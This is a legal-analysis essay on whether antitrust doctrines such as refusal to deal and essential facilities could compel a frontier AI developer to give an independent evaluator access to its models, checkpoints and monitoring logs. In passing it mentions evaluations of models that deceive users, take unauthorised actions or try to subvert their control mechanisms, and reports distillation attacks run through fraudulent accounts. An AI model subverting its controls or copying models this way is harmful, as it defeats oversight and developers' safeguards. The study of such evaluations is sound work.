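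Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests a narrower market. In its September edition, open and closed models could both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours. Open models could do those about four months later. A court might therefore accept a market for models that can do long, difficult work. D would still face other frontier developers there, and a lead of a few months is a weak basis for a monopoly. On present evidence, E probably could not show that any developer has monopoly power over frontier models generally. Its chances look better in coding, but it would need much more complete data than one gateway can supply.

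### D's own models as a market

E might prefer to define the market as access to D's models, because D would then have all of it. E also has a practical reason to prefer this definition, since testing another company's model reveals very little about D's. But courts rarely accept a market that consists of a single brand, because nearly every company is the only seller of its own brand.

The main exception comes from *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Kodak sold photocopiers, and independent companies repaired them. Kodak then restricted its spare parts to customers who did their own repairs or used Kodak's service. It argued that it could not exploit its customers this way, because buyers would notice the higher repair costs and choose another brand. The Supreme Court answered that buyers may not know a machine's lifetime cost when they choose it, and may find it too expensive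 to replace once they own it. A company can therefore face competition for the original product (the foremarket) and still have market power over parts or service for customers who have already bought it (the aftermarket).

Lower courts have since confined *Kodak* to fairly unusual facts. Under the Ninth Circuit's test in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), a plaintiff must show that buyers generally did not know about the aftermarket restriction when they bought the original product, that significant information costs kept them from estimating its lifetime cost, and that they faced significant switching costs. The proposed market must also satisfy the ordinary rules about substitutes.

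A recent case against the world's largest cloud computing company shows how demanding this is. The plaintiff ran a network that reduced delays for high-traffic websites, and its biggest customer was Epic Games, which hosted the video game Fortnite on the defendant's cloud. The plaintiff alleged that the defendant stopped cloud customers from using the network and steered Epic towards its own product, after which the plaintiff lost Epic and dissolved. According to A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company*, Judge Tana Lin dismissed the antitrust claims on 22 December 2025, finding that the plaintiff had adequately alleged switching costs but none of the other three elements.

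The plaintiff also claimed that the company had attempted to monopolize cloud computing as a whole. Lin agreed that the plaintiff had alleged a refusal to deal of the kind in *Aspen Skiing*, but dismissed this claim too. The company's 40% share was too small without allegations that its competitors could not expand, and the plaintiff had alleged only a general intent to monopolize. E's claim could likewise be dismissed if E gives a persuasive account of D's conduct but does not identify an adequate market.

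E would have particular trouble with the *Epic* test. Anyone can read D's terms before opening an account, so if the terms let D close accounts or forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, customers generally know of the restriction. Ordinary customers can often switch models easily. E cannot, because it wants to study D's model specifically, but courts define markets by what buyers in general would do. E also has not bought an original product that ties it to D, as Kodak's customers had.

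A company that has built its business around D's model is closer to a Kodak customer. It might depend on the model's particular behaviour and want it checked independently. E could try to define an aftermarket in services for such companies, much as Celonis did in its suit against SAP. Celonis sells process-mining software, which analyses a company's records to find inefficiencies, and many of its customers keep those records in SAP's software. *Cracks in the Data Door*, by Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau, describes Celonis's allegations that SAP bought Signavio, a competitor of Celonis, in 2021, and later made it harder and more expensive for SAP's customers to extract their own data for use with other companies' process-mining tools.

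In *Celonis SE v. SAP SE* (2025), Celonis claimed that SAP had monopolized a separate market for access to the data in SAP's software. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had doubts about whether data access was a separate product, but he let the claim proceed and left that question until after discovery. SAP also objected that Celonis had not specified SAP's share of the process-mining market. Chhabria replied that a company's ability to unilaterally restrict output or raise prices can also show market power, and that SAP could allegedly make process mining riskier and more expensive for locked-in customers.

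Not all of this reasoning applies to E. The records belonged to SAP's customers, whereas the models belong to D. Chhabria also stressed that Celonis challenged only SAP's dealings with its customers, so the case was not about a refusal to deal. E's position would be closer to Celonis's if D stopped its business customers from letting E test systems they had built on D's model. When D closes E's own account, nobody else's property is involved, and access for testing is hard to separate from the API access that D sells for every other purpose.

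A plaintiff does not always need an aftermarket. Albertson and colleagues contrast *Celonis* with the claims that CREXi, a commercial property marketplace, brought against CoStar. CREXi defined ordinary markets for property listings, information and auctions, and alleged that CoStar monopolized them through its restrictions on data. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal of those claims. E could likewise use the market for frontier models and argue that D protected its position there by cutting off testing, but E would then have to prove that D had monopoly power in that market.

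### Whether E competes with D

The Supreme Court's refusal-to-deal cases mostly concern companies that turned away competitors. Most evaluators do not sell AI models, so they do not compete with a developer in its main business. If E competes with D at all, it probably does so in evaluation or in related products such as monitoring software.

Evaluating AI is a growing business. Companies such as Schellman sell AI assurance, in which an outside assessor checks a system or its safeguards against set criteria. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering from AICPA and AIUC that combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs Schellman and so has an interest in promoting this work, but the fact that companies sell it makes a market for evaluation services at least plausible.

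D's place in that market is less clear. D tests its own models, but if it sells no evaluations, its share of sales is zero. E could cite *Alcoa*, where Judge Hand counted the aluminium the company used in its own factories as well as what it sold. The analogy is imperfect because a buyer who wants an independent evaluation cannot get one from D, so D's internal tests are a poor substitute for E's work.

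The argument is stronger for monitoring and diagnostic tools, which do not have to come from an independent company. One of the assessors that OpenAI signed in November was Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire will use its own platform to help monitor and debug OpenAI's training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A developer that buys such a company could gain both a product to sell and a reason to keep other toolmakers away from its models.

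Suppose D bought a monitoring company, sold the company's tool to businesses that use D's models, and cut off E, which sells a competing tool. E's position would resemble Celonis's after SAP bought Signavio. E would be losing sales to D's own product, and its complaint would no longer rest on a critical report.

Erik Hovenkamp, in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), explains why this difference should matter. He imagines a company that has built the only satellites able to deliver fast internet to rural areas. In a primary refusal, the company will not let competitors use its satellites to sell their own internet service. This excludes them from the company's main market, and forcing it to share would reduce the profit that made the satellites worth building. In a secondary refusal, the company blocks other companies' internet telephone services so that its subscribers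 have to use the one it offers. Forcing it to carry those services would leave its satellite monopoly intact.

Hovenkamp compares a secondary refusal to tying, in which a company sells one product only to customers who also buy another. He argues that courts should judge the two by similar standards and remain much more cautious about primary refusals. If E wanted D's weights to build a competing model, D could object that sharing them would reward a company that had not paid for the research. Ordering D to let E's monitoring tool work with its API would do far less to discourage D from training new models.

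Hovenkamp observed, however, that courts apply the same strict rule to both kinds of refusal, and that no plaintiff had won since *Trinko*. Novell lost to Microsoft even though their dispute had much in common with a secondary refusal, since Microsoft dominated operating systems and the two companies competed in office software. An evaluator that sells no product in competition with D has a weaker case still, because even Hovenkamp's more generous standard is for refusals to deal with actual or potential competitors.

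Some claims of this general type survive a motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports that a New York judge let Particle Health, a competitor of the health-records company Epic Systems, pursue claims including monopoly leveraging, which means using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Trinko* that a leveraging claim requires anticompetitive conduct and a dangerous probability that the defendant will monopolize the second market. E would have to show that D was likely to take over monitoring software, not just that D had made E's product worse.

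### Antitrust injury and standing

The Supreme Court set out the antitrust injury requirement in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, which made bowling equipment, took over several bowling centres that could not pay their debts to it. Competing centres sued, arguing that they would have earned more if Brunswick had let the failing centres close. The Court held that a plaintiff must show "injury of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent". The plaintiffs had earned less because competition continued, so they could not recover. In *Cargill v. Monfort* (1986) the Court applied the same requirement to plaintiffs who seek an injunction, as E would.

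One way to apply *Brunswick* to E is to imagine that D had no monopoly. If ten equally good developers were competing and D closed E's account, E would still be unable to test D's model, so E's loss comes from D's decision and not from its monopoly. The analysis changes if E sells a monitoring tool and D is trying to take over that business, because E's lost sales would then be part of the harm to competition.

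Under the doctrine of antitrust standing, courts also ask whether the plaintiff is the right person to sue. In *Associated General Contractors* (1983), a carpenters' union alleged that a contractors' association had pressured landowners and builders to hire non-union companies. The Supreme Court held that the union could not sue. It was neither a customer nor a competitor in the market where trade was restrained, its losses were indirect and speculative, and the businesses under pressure could sue for themselves. The Court also worried that several plaintiffs might recover for the same harm.

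Three justices in *Trinko* would have decided the case on standing alone. The plaintiff, a law firm, was a customer of AT&T, and Justice Stevens wrote that its injury was "purely derivative" of AT&T's. A court would have had to work out how much of the firm's poor service was Verizon's fault and then avoid compensating both the firm and AT&T for the same wrong. AT&T was better placed to sue. The majority dismissed the claim for other reasons and did not decide the standing question.

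E is at least a direct customer of D, which helps its claim over the closed account more than its claim over the checkpoints. E's request for an injunction also avoids the problem of dividing up damages, as the Court recognised in *Cargill*. But dealing with the defendant does not by itself give a customer standing, and E would still need to show an injury caused by reduced competition.

### Danger to the public and harm to competition

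E might say that the real victims of D's refusal are people whom an untested model could hurt. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court explained why antitrust courts do not weigh such dangers. The society's ethics code forbade engineers to compete on price, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. Stevens, writing for the Court, refused to consider whether competition in the profession was good or bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and anyone who wanted an exception should ask Congress.

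The engineers were defending an agreement among themselves, so the decision does not directly define the harm that E must prove. But a court that rejects the dangers of competition as an excuse for a restraint is unlikely to condemn a refusal to deal merely because the refusal is dangerous. For the same reason, D could not defend excluding a competitor by arguing that competition between AI developers makes the world less safe. D's concern that outsiders might leak its weights is different, because it would apply whether or not the outsiders were competitors.

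E's best answer is that safety is part of a product's quality. Suppose a bank is choosing between D's model and a competitor's to handle customer accounts, and E finds that D's model is more likely to take actions nobody authorised. The bank might choose the competitor's, and D would have to improve its model or cut its price. If D can stop E from running the tests, it may keep customers it would otherwise have lost. Desai writes that the details of an independent assessment already shape the decisions of executives who buy AI systems. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court accepted that withholding information from buyers can harm competition, though that case involved an agreement among competitors.

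This would turn E's complaint into a recognisable antitrust theory, but E would need evidence for each step. It could look for customers who switched after reading its earlier reports, or for internal messages in which D's staff worried about losing sales. D would reply that buyers can run their own tests, consult public benchmarks or read other evaluators' work. D might add that buyers will become suspicious if it is the only major developer that refuses independent tests. That suspicion is less likely to protect buyers if D shuts out its harshest critic but keeps working with friendlier evaluators, because few customers would notice.

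Courts may also doubt that missing information has a large effect. When a company accuses a competitor of misleading customers, the Ninth Circuit presumes that the harm to competition is minimal unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. A judge could easily take a similar view of a refusal to permit tests, though it differs from a false advertisement. The theory is strongest for the closed account, because E used it to test models that customers were comparing at the time. It is harder to argue that customers would choose differently if E could examine training checkpoints that nobody can buy, although such research might still reveal faults in the finished product.

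The theory also creates a new standing problem, because if D's customers lack the information they need to compare models, they and competing developers are harmed most directly. E might rely on *Blue Shield of Virginia v. McCready* (1982), in which a patient sued because her health plan paid for psychotherapy from psychiatrists but not from psychologists. The alleged conspiracy was aimed at the psychologists, but the Supreme Court let her sue because denying patients reimbursement was the means of carrying it out. E could argue that silencing evaluators was D's means of keeping customers uninformed, but a similar argument by the law firm in *Trinko* did not persuade Justice Stevens.

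### When the government sues

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could sue over D's treatment of E even if E could not, because they need not show antitrust injury or standing. They could also rely on the harm to D's customers without finding a customer willing to sue. Both agencies can demand documents and testimony before they file a case, so they could investigate D's motives while E would have only suspicions. State attorneys general have less of an advantage, because when they seek an injunction under the Clayton Act they use the same provision as private plaintiffs.

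A federal agency would still have to define a market and prove that D had monopoly power in it. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled against the Federal Trade Commission in its case against Meta because the agency had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. The agency had left TikTok and YouTube out of its proposed market, but the judge found that they now competed with Facebook and Instagram. The ruling came nearly five years after the agency first sued. AI models are changing faster than social networks did, so a market definition that looked accurate when the government filed its complaint might be badly out of date by the trial.

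The government would also control the case. It could decline to sue, or settle on terms that gave D's business customers more information about D's models without restoring E's account.

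## The essential facilities test applied to an AI model

E's claim under *Aspen Skiing* depends on how D dealt with E in the past and what D gave up by stopping. A claim under the essential facilities doctrine depends mainly on what D controls and whether a competitor can manage without it. The doctrine could therefore, in principle, cover even the training checkpoints, which D has never shared with E. But courts developed it for facilities such as railway bridges and telephone lines, and an AI model fits it awkwardly.

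### From railway bridges to telephone lines

Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). Twenty-four railroads met at St. Louis, but none passed through it because the Mississippi and steep hills stood in the way. Railway cars reached the river over short connecting lines and crossed it on two bridges or by ferry. In 1889 several railroads set up a company that took over the first bridge, then the second, and finally the ferry. When the Rock Island railroad tried to buy the ferry company for its own route into the city, the owners bid against it and eventually let it join them. By the time the government sued, fourteen railroads owned every practical route across the river.

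The other railroads could apparently use these routes for the same charges as the owners, but they had no enforceable right to do so, and any one owner could veto a newcomer. The Court held that the owners had violated both sections of the Sherman Act. The government wanted the Court to break up the company, but the Court instead told the owners to admit any railroad that wished to join and to serve the rest on terms as nearly equal as possible. If they could not agree on a plan, the company would be broken up. Justice Lurton, who wrote the opinion, called the situation at St. Louis "most extraordinary" and said that railroads could ordinarily build a shared terminal and keep others out.

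Evaluators who test models with the developer's consent resemble the outside railroads, which had access but could not insist on it. The case is still a weak precedent against D, because the St. Louis railroads had acted together and bought up competing routes, whereas D acts alone and trained its own models.

In *Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977), the lease on a Washington football stadium prevented a second professional team from playing there. According to Guggenberger (2021), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*, the federal appeals court in Washington was the first US court to rely on the essential facilities doctrine by name. It said that a facility is essential if duplicating it would be economically infeasible and exclusion would severely handicap potential entrants, even if the facility is not indispensable.

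The Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983) contains the test that courts still use. MCI carried long-distance calls between cities using microwave towers, but it needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers' telephones. AT&T refused some of the connections. To win, MCI had to show that:

1. a monopolist controlled the essential facility;
2. a competitor could not practically or reasonably duplicate it;
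3. the monopolist had denied the competitor the use of it;
4. the monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

MCI met this test for the local lines. Duplicating them would have required millions of miles of cable, and regulators would not have authorised such a wasteful project. MCI also wanted to use AT&T's long-distance lines to serve cities that its own towers did not reach. The court rejected that claim because building long-distance lines was MCI's main business and MCI had not shown that it could not build more.

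The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine. It avoided the question in *Aspen Skiing*, although the lower court had called the joint ticket an essential facility, and again in *Trinko*. Lower courts have recognised the doctrine, but Pitofsky reports in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine Under United States Antitrust Law* that plaintiffs rarely win. He also reports that virtually every court to consider such a claim has used the *MCI* test. Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote before *Trinko* and in support of a company bringing an essential facilities claim in Europe.

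### Whether E could duplicate what D controls

E would find it as hard to show that D is a monopolist under this test as under any other theory. The fourth element, feasibility, also covers D's business reasons for refusing, and it applies differently to software than to a bridge. D's three refusals differ most on duplication and denial.

Whether E can replace its closed account depends on what it used the account for. If E used D's model as a tool, such as to grade other models' answers, it could buy a competitor's model or run an open-weight one. The replacement might be worse or cost more, but that alone would not make D's model essential. In *Twin Laboratories v. Weider* (1990), a maker of nutritional supplements sued a competitor for refusing to let it advertise in the competitor's bodybuilding magazines. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, required the plaintiff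 to show "more than inconvenience, or even some economic loss".

If E used the account to test D's model, a competitor's model is no substitute. D could argue that E can access the model another way, such as through Vercel's gateway or the account of a business that uses D's model. The facility must be otherwise unavailable, so E's claim would be much stronger if D had also blocked these routes.

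Only D can supply a model that D has not released. E could wait and test the finished product, which might be enough for a report to help buyers choose between models. But E would lose the early warning and the chance to test without safeguards.

E's request for the checkpoints is its weakest under *Aspen Skiing* but its strongest on this element, because the checkpoints are the hardest to duplicate. Even if E could afford to train a comparable model, its checkpoints would show how E's model had developed, not how D's had. The *MCI* ruling on long-distance lines would give D a good argument against another developer that wanted its weights, because training models is that developer's own business. The argument would be weak against E, which does not train frontier models.

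### Two meanings of "essential"

A model can be essential as a product or as an object of study. D's model probably has substitutes as a product, but it has none as an object of study, because testing every other model would not show whether D's model deceives its users.

The doctrine protects only access that a company needs in order to compete. In *AliveCor*, the Ninth Circuit adopted an earlier court's definition of an essential facility as one "to which access is necessary if one wishes to compete". Other Ninth Circuit decisions that Pitofsky cites also require that control of the facility carry the power to eliminate competition. These requirements follow from the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization. The Seventh Circuit was concerned that AT&T could use its local lines to extend its monopoly into long-distance calls. Refusing access to someone who only wanted to inspect the lines for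 faults would not have raised that concern.

E has much the same problem as a critic who is banned from a restaurant. The critic cannot review that restaurant by eating somewhere else, so it is impossible to duplicate. But the ban does not stop anyone from opening another restaurant, and the critic can still compete with other critics by reviewing the rest of the city. Likewise, E can learn how D's model behaves only from that model, which helps E prove that it cannot duplicate the model but not that it needs the model to compete.

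E could close this gap if it sold a monitoring tool that works only with D's models and D sold a competing one. E could not stay in that business without access. Nachbar (2023) points out in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer* that the *Kodak* case about photocopier repairs would easily fit the *MCI* test, because the independent repair companies had no other source of parts and Kodak could readily have supplied them. E's monitoring business would resemble theirs if a court accepted a market limited to tools for D's models.

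How much E would have to prove might also depend on where it sued. Under *Hecht*, a severe handicap could be enough, and a company that sells monitoring for D's models would plainly suffer one if it could not use them. A court that instead asked whether D could eliminate competition would look at how other toolmakers were doing. If D still supplied five of them, shutting out E might make little difference to customers.

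### Apple's heart-rate data

AliveCor's claim failed even though Apple did not contest on appeal that apps for analysing heart rhythms on the Apple Watch were a separate market, or that it had monopoly power there. AliveCor argued that it needed the old workout readings, or something equivalent, to compete with Apple's feature for detecting irregular rhythms.

Friedland rejected this argument because Apple's feature did not use the old readings either. It used different measurements, which the watch records from time to time while the wearer is still, and which Apple shared with AliveCor and other developers. The old readings were not essential if Apple could compete without them, and if some kind of heart-rate data was essential, AliveCor already had the kind that Apple used.

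AliveCor replied that the shared measurements allowed only "a worse version" of Apple's feature, and that no competitor had managed to build an alternative with them. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that a monopolist need not supply whatever a competitor believes would let it make a better product than the monopolist's own.

This gives courts a fairly simple comparison, and its result for E would depend on how D's monitoring tool works. Suppose the tool reads only the model's input and output text. E can get the same text through an ordinary account, so it could not demand the model's activations to build a more sensitive tool. If D's tool does read activations and D keeps them from E, *AliveCor* is much easier to distinguish. E would need discovery to find out what D's tool reads.

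The comparison is less useful to an evaluator that sells no such tool. D's own safety staff probably work with checkpoints and monitoring records, and E could argue that it is asking only for what they have. But Friedland compared AliveCor's data with the data behind a competing Apple feature. If D's staff test models only for D, they are not offering a product that competes with E's.

### When partial access counts as denial

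D might offer E access on restrictive terms rather than refuse it completely. It could provide an account but withhold the logs (the model's raw reasoning and D's monitoring records), allow only a few days for testing, or give E everything it asked for on condition that E publish nothing.

Poor access can amount to denial. AT&T insisted on connecting MCI's lines at each customer's premises, using equipment that MCI considered unsuitable for heavy traffic. An AT&T study had predicted "degraded service, higher costs to the customer". The Seventh Circuit upheld the jury's verdict against AT&T on this point too. The judge had told the jury to find AT&T liable only if it had knowingly provided inappropriate equipment or services with an improper intent, so an honest disagreement about the best technical arrangement would not have made AT&T liable.

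Later decisions are less generous. As Friedland explains, the doctrine requires nondiscriminatory access, and the Ninth Circuit does not guarantee competitors access "in the most profitable manner". An account without logs would therefore probably count as access if D's other customers did not get logs and D's competing products did not use them. E would have a better argument if D gave the logs to a favoured toolmaker.

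A short testing window is harder to judge, because the time E needs depends on the test. Three days may be enough for a standard set of questions but too short for an experiment that involves further training of the model. A court could look at how long D gave other outsiders and how long D's own product team had worked with the same version. An internal message in which a D employee admitted that nobody could do the work in three days would be valuable evidence, much like AT&T's study.

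The ban on publishing leaves E free to run its tests but may make the results worthless to it. AT&T's managers had considered a similar tactic, "restricting the use other carriers may make of our facilities", and the Seventh Circuit treated this as evidence of an improper purpose. Whether a ban keeps E from competing depends on what E sells. If the ban covers only public statements, a company that gives confidential reports to banks can carry on as before. The same ban would defeat the whole purpose of an evaluator that exists to inform the public, but antitrust law is least concerned with that kind of loss.

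D could more easily defend a narrower restriction, such as requiring E to leave out instructions for making a weapon or to wait until D has fixed a security flaw before publishing it. E could still report most of its findings. A rule that let D delete any criticism would be closer to a refusal.

### Whether the doctrine should survive

Many antitrust scholars would prefer that courts not use the doctrine. The best-known criticism is a 1989 article by Phillip Areeda, a Harvard law professor, who called the doctrine "an epithet in need of limiting principles". He proposed six limits, which Nachbar says include using the doctrine only in very exceptional cases, examining the reasons for the refusal, and ordering access only where a regulator is available to supervise it. In *Trinko*, by contrast, the Supreme Court treated regulators' power to order sharing as a reason not to apply the doctrine.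 Pitofsky notes that even Areeda thought *MCI* was "probably correct".

Nachbar finds Areeda's limits too vague to help much. Nachbar's more basic objection is that monopolization requires anticompetitive conduct, but none of the four *MCI* elements does. A plaintiff who can prove such conduct does not need the doctrine, and calling a facility essential should not excuse a plaintiff from proving it. Nachbar would therefore treat access as a remedy that a court can order after finding a violation on other grounds, as in the case against Microsoft over Windows and internet browsers.

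Under the *MCI* test, E would not have to prove that D closed E's account to protect a monopoly, which is the part of the *Aspen Skiing* claim that E is least able to prove. On Nachbar's view, E would have to prove some such misconduct first. E might be able to do so if D had threatened to cut off business customers that hired E, and a court could then order D to restore the account as part of the remedy.

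Guggenberger thinks courts have abandoned a useful doctrine because of bad economics. Under one theory, a monopolist can collect only one monopoly profit from a chain of related products, and so has no reason to shut efficient companies out of the next market. Guggenberger regards this as an exception that courts have turned into a rule. Under another, a platform's owner will welcome good products built on it because they make the platform more valuable. Guggenberger argues that this does not hold in the long run. Guggenberger discloses consulting work for entities whose interests conflict with those of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple.

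The second theory is somewhat persuasive for monitoring tools. A good tool from E could make D's models safer to use and easier to sell, so D would often want E to have access. D's incentives change if it starts selling its own tool, or if E's tests mostly give customers reasons to buy from someone else. In those situations, Guggenberger's doubts about letting the platform's owner decide who gets access seem reasonable.

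The idea has had support in Congress. In 2020 Democratic staff of a House subcommittee and a separate Republican report endorsed access rights to essential facilities. Members of both parties introduced a bill in 2021 to make large online platforms work with competing services, but it did not become law. But the right Guggenberger defends belongs to competitors, as it does under *MCI*. A revival of the doctrine could help E if it sold a monitoring tool, but not if it only wanted to test D's models and publish the results.

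## Where the comparison with physical bottlenecks fails

E would still have to satisfy the fourth part of the *MCI* test by showing that D could feasibly give it access. Judges developed this requirement for facilities with limited room. In *Hecht*, the football stadium case, the appeals court said that an owner need not share a facility if sharing would be impractical or would stop the owner from serving its own customers adequately. Sharing a bridge or a stadium can easily crowd out the owner's customers, but sharing a file of model weights cannot, because D can copy it as often as it likes. However, E needs more than the file, and the ease of copying also gives D reasons to refuse that a bridge owner does not have.

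### Rival and non-rival goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and non-rival otherwise. Frischmann (2005) uses an apple and an idea as the two extremes. An eaten apple is gone, but any number of people can use the same idea. Excludability is a separate property that depends on how hard it is to keep others from using the good. Apples are easy to lock up, but an idea is easy to withhold only while it stays secret.

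Many facilities are neither fully rival nor fully nonrival. Frischmann calls them partially (non)rival: they have a limited capacity that many people can share and that renews over time. An extra car on a highway slows other drivers at rush hour but not when the road is empty. The owner can add lanes, charge more at busy times or, in Frischmann's example, keep big trucks off the road until traffic thins.

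What people loosely call "the model" is a bundle of goods with different properties:

| What E would use | Does E's use leave less for others? | Can D easily keep E out? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | No | Yes, until a copy leaks |
| Monitoring records | No | Yes, until a copy leaks |
| Computing power | Yes, when D's chips are fully in use | Mostly, though a banned customer may come back under another name |
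| Staff time | Yes | Yes |
| Secure workspace | Yes, once it is full | Yes |

Computing power resembles the highway. A chip's idle hours cannot be saved for later, so a test run at a quiet time takes little or nothing from anyone else. A railway bridge also has quiet hours, so the difference between a bridge and a model served over the internet is partly one of degree.

### What an evaluation uses up

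A hypothetical example shows how large the degree can be. Suppose E's evaluation uses 2 billion tokens and D charges $10 per million, so E pays $20,000. If D serves 100 trillion tokens a month, the evaluation takes 0.002% of D's monthly output, or about 52 seconds of average production. At the same price, D's monthly sales are $1 billion.

By contrast, if a railway bridge can carry 100 trains a day and is already full, a newcomer's daily train takes 1% of its capacity and displaces someone else's. D's chips may also be fully used, since developers do run short of computing capacity, as Anthropic said it had when it cut back Windsurf's access. But E would displace very little, could run most of its tests overnight, and would pay as much as the customers it displaced.

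Even giving E free access would cost D less than the list price. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explain that a developer pays a very large fixed cost to train a model and a low additional cost for each use. If running the model costs D $4 of every $10 it charges, an evaluation with a list price of $20,000 costs D $8,000 to serve.

Internal access mostly uses up people's time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a November 2026 agreement for a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. They will study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter arrangement, in which its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

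The evaluators supply this labour themselves, but they also need help from the developer. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promises to provide Apollo Research with training checkpoints, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, computing power and "researchers who can provide context". If D's engineers spend one hour helping for every eight hours that a team of this size works, D loses three person-months. At an assumed $40,000 a month, that is $120,000, or six times the price of the tokens in the earlier example. The cost could be much higher if the only engineers who understand a training run are busy with the next one. Vipra and Korinek list talent among the scarce inputs.

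Space is limited too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment and procedures for discussions with employees among the protocols for its four assessors. Each new team needs room to work and people to answer its questions, so a developer that can host four teams may be unable to host forty. This limit is much closer to the problem of the crowded bridge.

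### The capacity defence

D would therefore struggle to defend the closed account by saying it had no room for E. AT&T tried a related defence against MCI. *Essential Facilities, Infrastructure, and Open Access*, which Frischmann and Waller wrote for government hearings in 2006, recounts that AT&T refused to connect MCI's lines and blamed existing regulations and the risk to its network. The courts found these excuses inadequate and often pretextual. The Seventh Circuit also noted that MCI had not asked for preferential access.

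That last point is useful for the closed account, because E wants only what every other customer can buy. It is less useful for pre-release testing, which ordinary customers do not get, although D would find it hard to call E's request preferential if other evaluators already had the same access. E's request for checkpoints is preferential unless D has given other outsiders access to them.

Feasibility also covers D's business reasons for refusing, so D could grant that it has plenty of spare computing power and still argue that access would expose it to losses unrelated to capacity.

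### Leaked weights

A railroad that uses a bridge depends on the bridge's owner for every crossing, so the owner can stop it if it breaks the rules. But someone who obtains D's weights has the whole model and can run it without D. Weights are easy to share because they are easy to copy, and for the same reason D cannot recall a leaked file, however quickly it ends the relationship.

The expected loss may be much larger than the cost of computing. Suppose that a leak would cost D $1 billion and that giving E a copy of the weights raised the chance of a leak by 0.1 percentage points. The expected cost would be $1 million, or fifty times what E paid for its tokens. Both figures are hypothetical, and D would have to produce evidence for them. Even a careful evaluator with an excellent record could present a risk of this size. The calculation leaves out harm to the public, which could be severe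 if whoever obtained the weights removed the model's safeguards.

The risk to D depends largely on whether E needs a copy of the weights. OpenAI's agreement with METR, as Mowshowitz quotes it, covers "sampling relevant checkpoints" from the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR could run those checkpoints and collect their answers without taking the files. An evaluator on D's premises might still remember or record confidential details, but it would be much less likely to lose the weights.

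### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor does not need the weights to copy some of what a model can do. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing it to Claude without permission:

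| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has an interest in publicising such cases, which it cites in support of US export controls on chips, but there is other evidence. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported in November that Reuters had examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated efforts to train domestic models on American ones.

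An evaluation that takes less than a minute of D's monthly output could still supply a useful set of training data for distillation. If each exchange in E's evaluation averages 2,000 tokens, 2 billion tokens make a million exchanges, more than six times DeepSeek's figure. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of technical defences against distillation, suggests that far fewer may be enough. It describes attackers who replicate a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars, and finds that defences which alter or restrict the model's answers generally do not prevent this.

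An evaluation can also look like distillation. *DistillGuard* notes that a developer cannot tell a single distillation query from a legitimate one. Anthropic instead looks for patterns, such as huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow capability. But an evaluator who asks a model the same question thousands of times creates much the same pattern. A developer might honestly mistake the evaluator for someone trying to copy the model, at least until it checked who the evaluator was.

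The risk grows with the depth of access. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that developers see detailed outputs, including reasoning traces and token probabilities (the model's estimates of which token should come next), as a potential loss of intellectual property. Evaluators ask for one of these outputs, the raw reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also sought reasoning, by asking Claude to write out step by step the thinking behind answers it had already completed.

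These are good reasons for D to control access, but weaker reasons to close E's account. D knows who E is, and E does not train competing models. D could forbid E to train on the answers or pass them on, and could limit the volume of E's tests. D also sells the same answers to its other customers, so removing one identified evaluator would do little to stop a competitor with thousands of false accounts. Anthropic did find that copiers often exploited security research programmes, educational accounts and startup accounts to set up fraudulent accounts, and it responded by strengthening verification for those groups.

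### The case for open access to infrastructure

Some scholars regard non-rivalry as a reason for courts to require more sharing. Waller and Frischmann (2008), in *Revitalizing Essential Facilities*, propose to identify essential facilities with an economic theory of infrastructure. Their 2006 paper gives three conditions for calling something infrastructure:

1. people can use it without using it up;
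2. most of the demand comes from people who need it to produce something else;
3. they can produce a wide range of goods and services with it.

Roads, telephone networks and the internet meet these conditions. Frischmann and Waller see no theoretical reason why a computer program, or even an idea, could not meet them.

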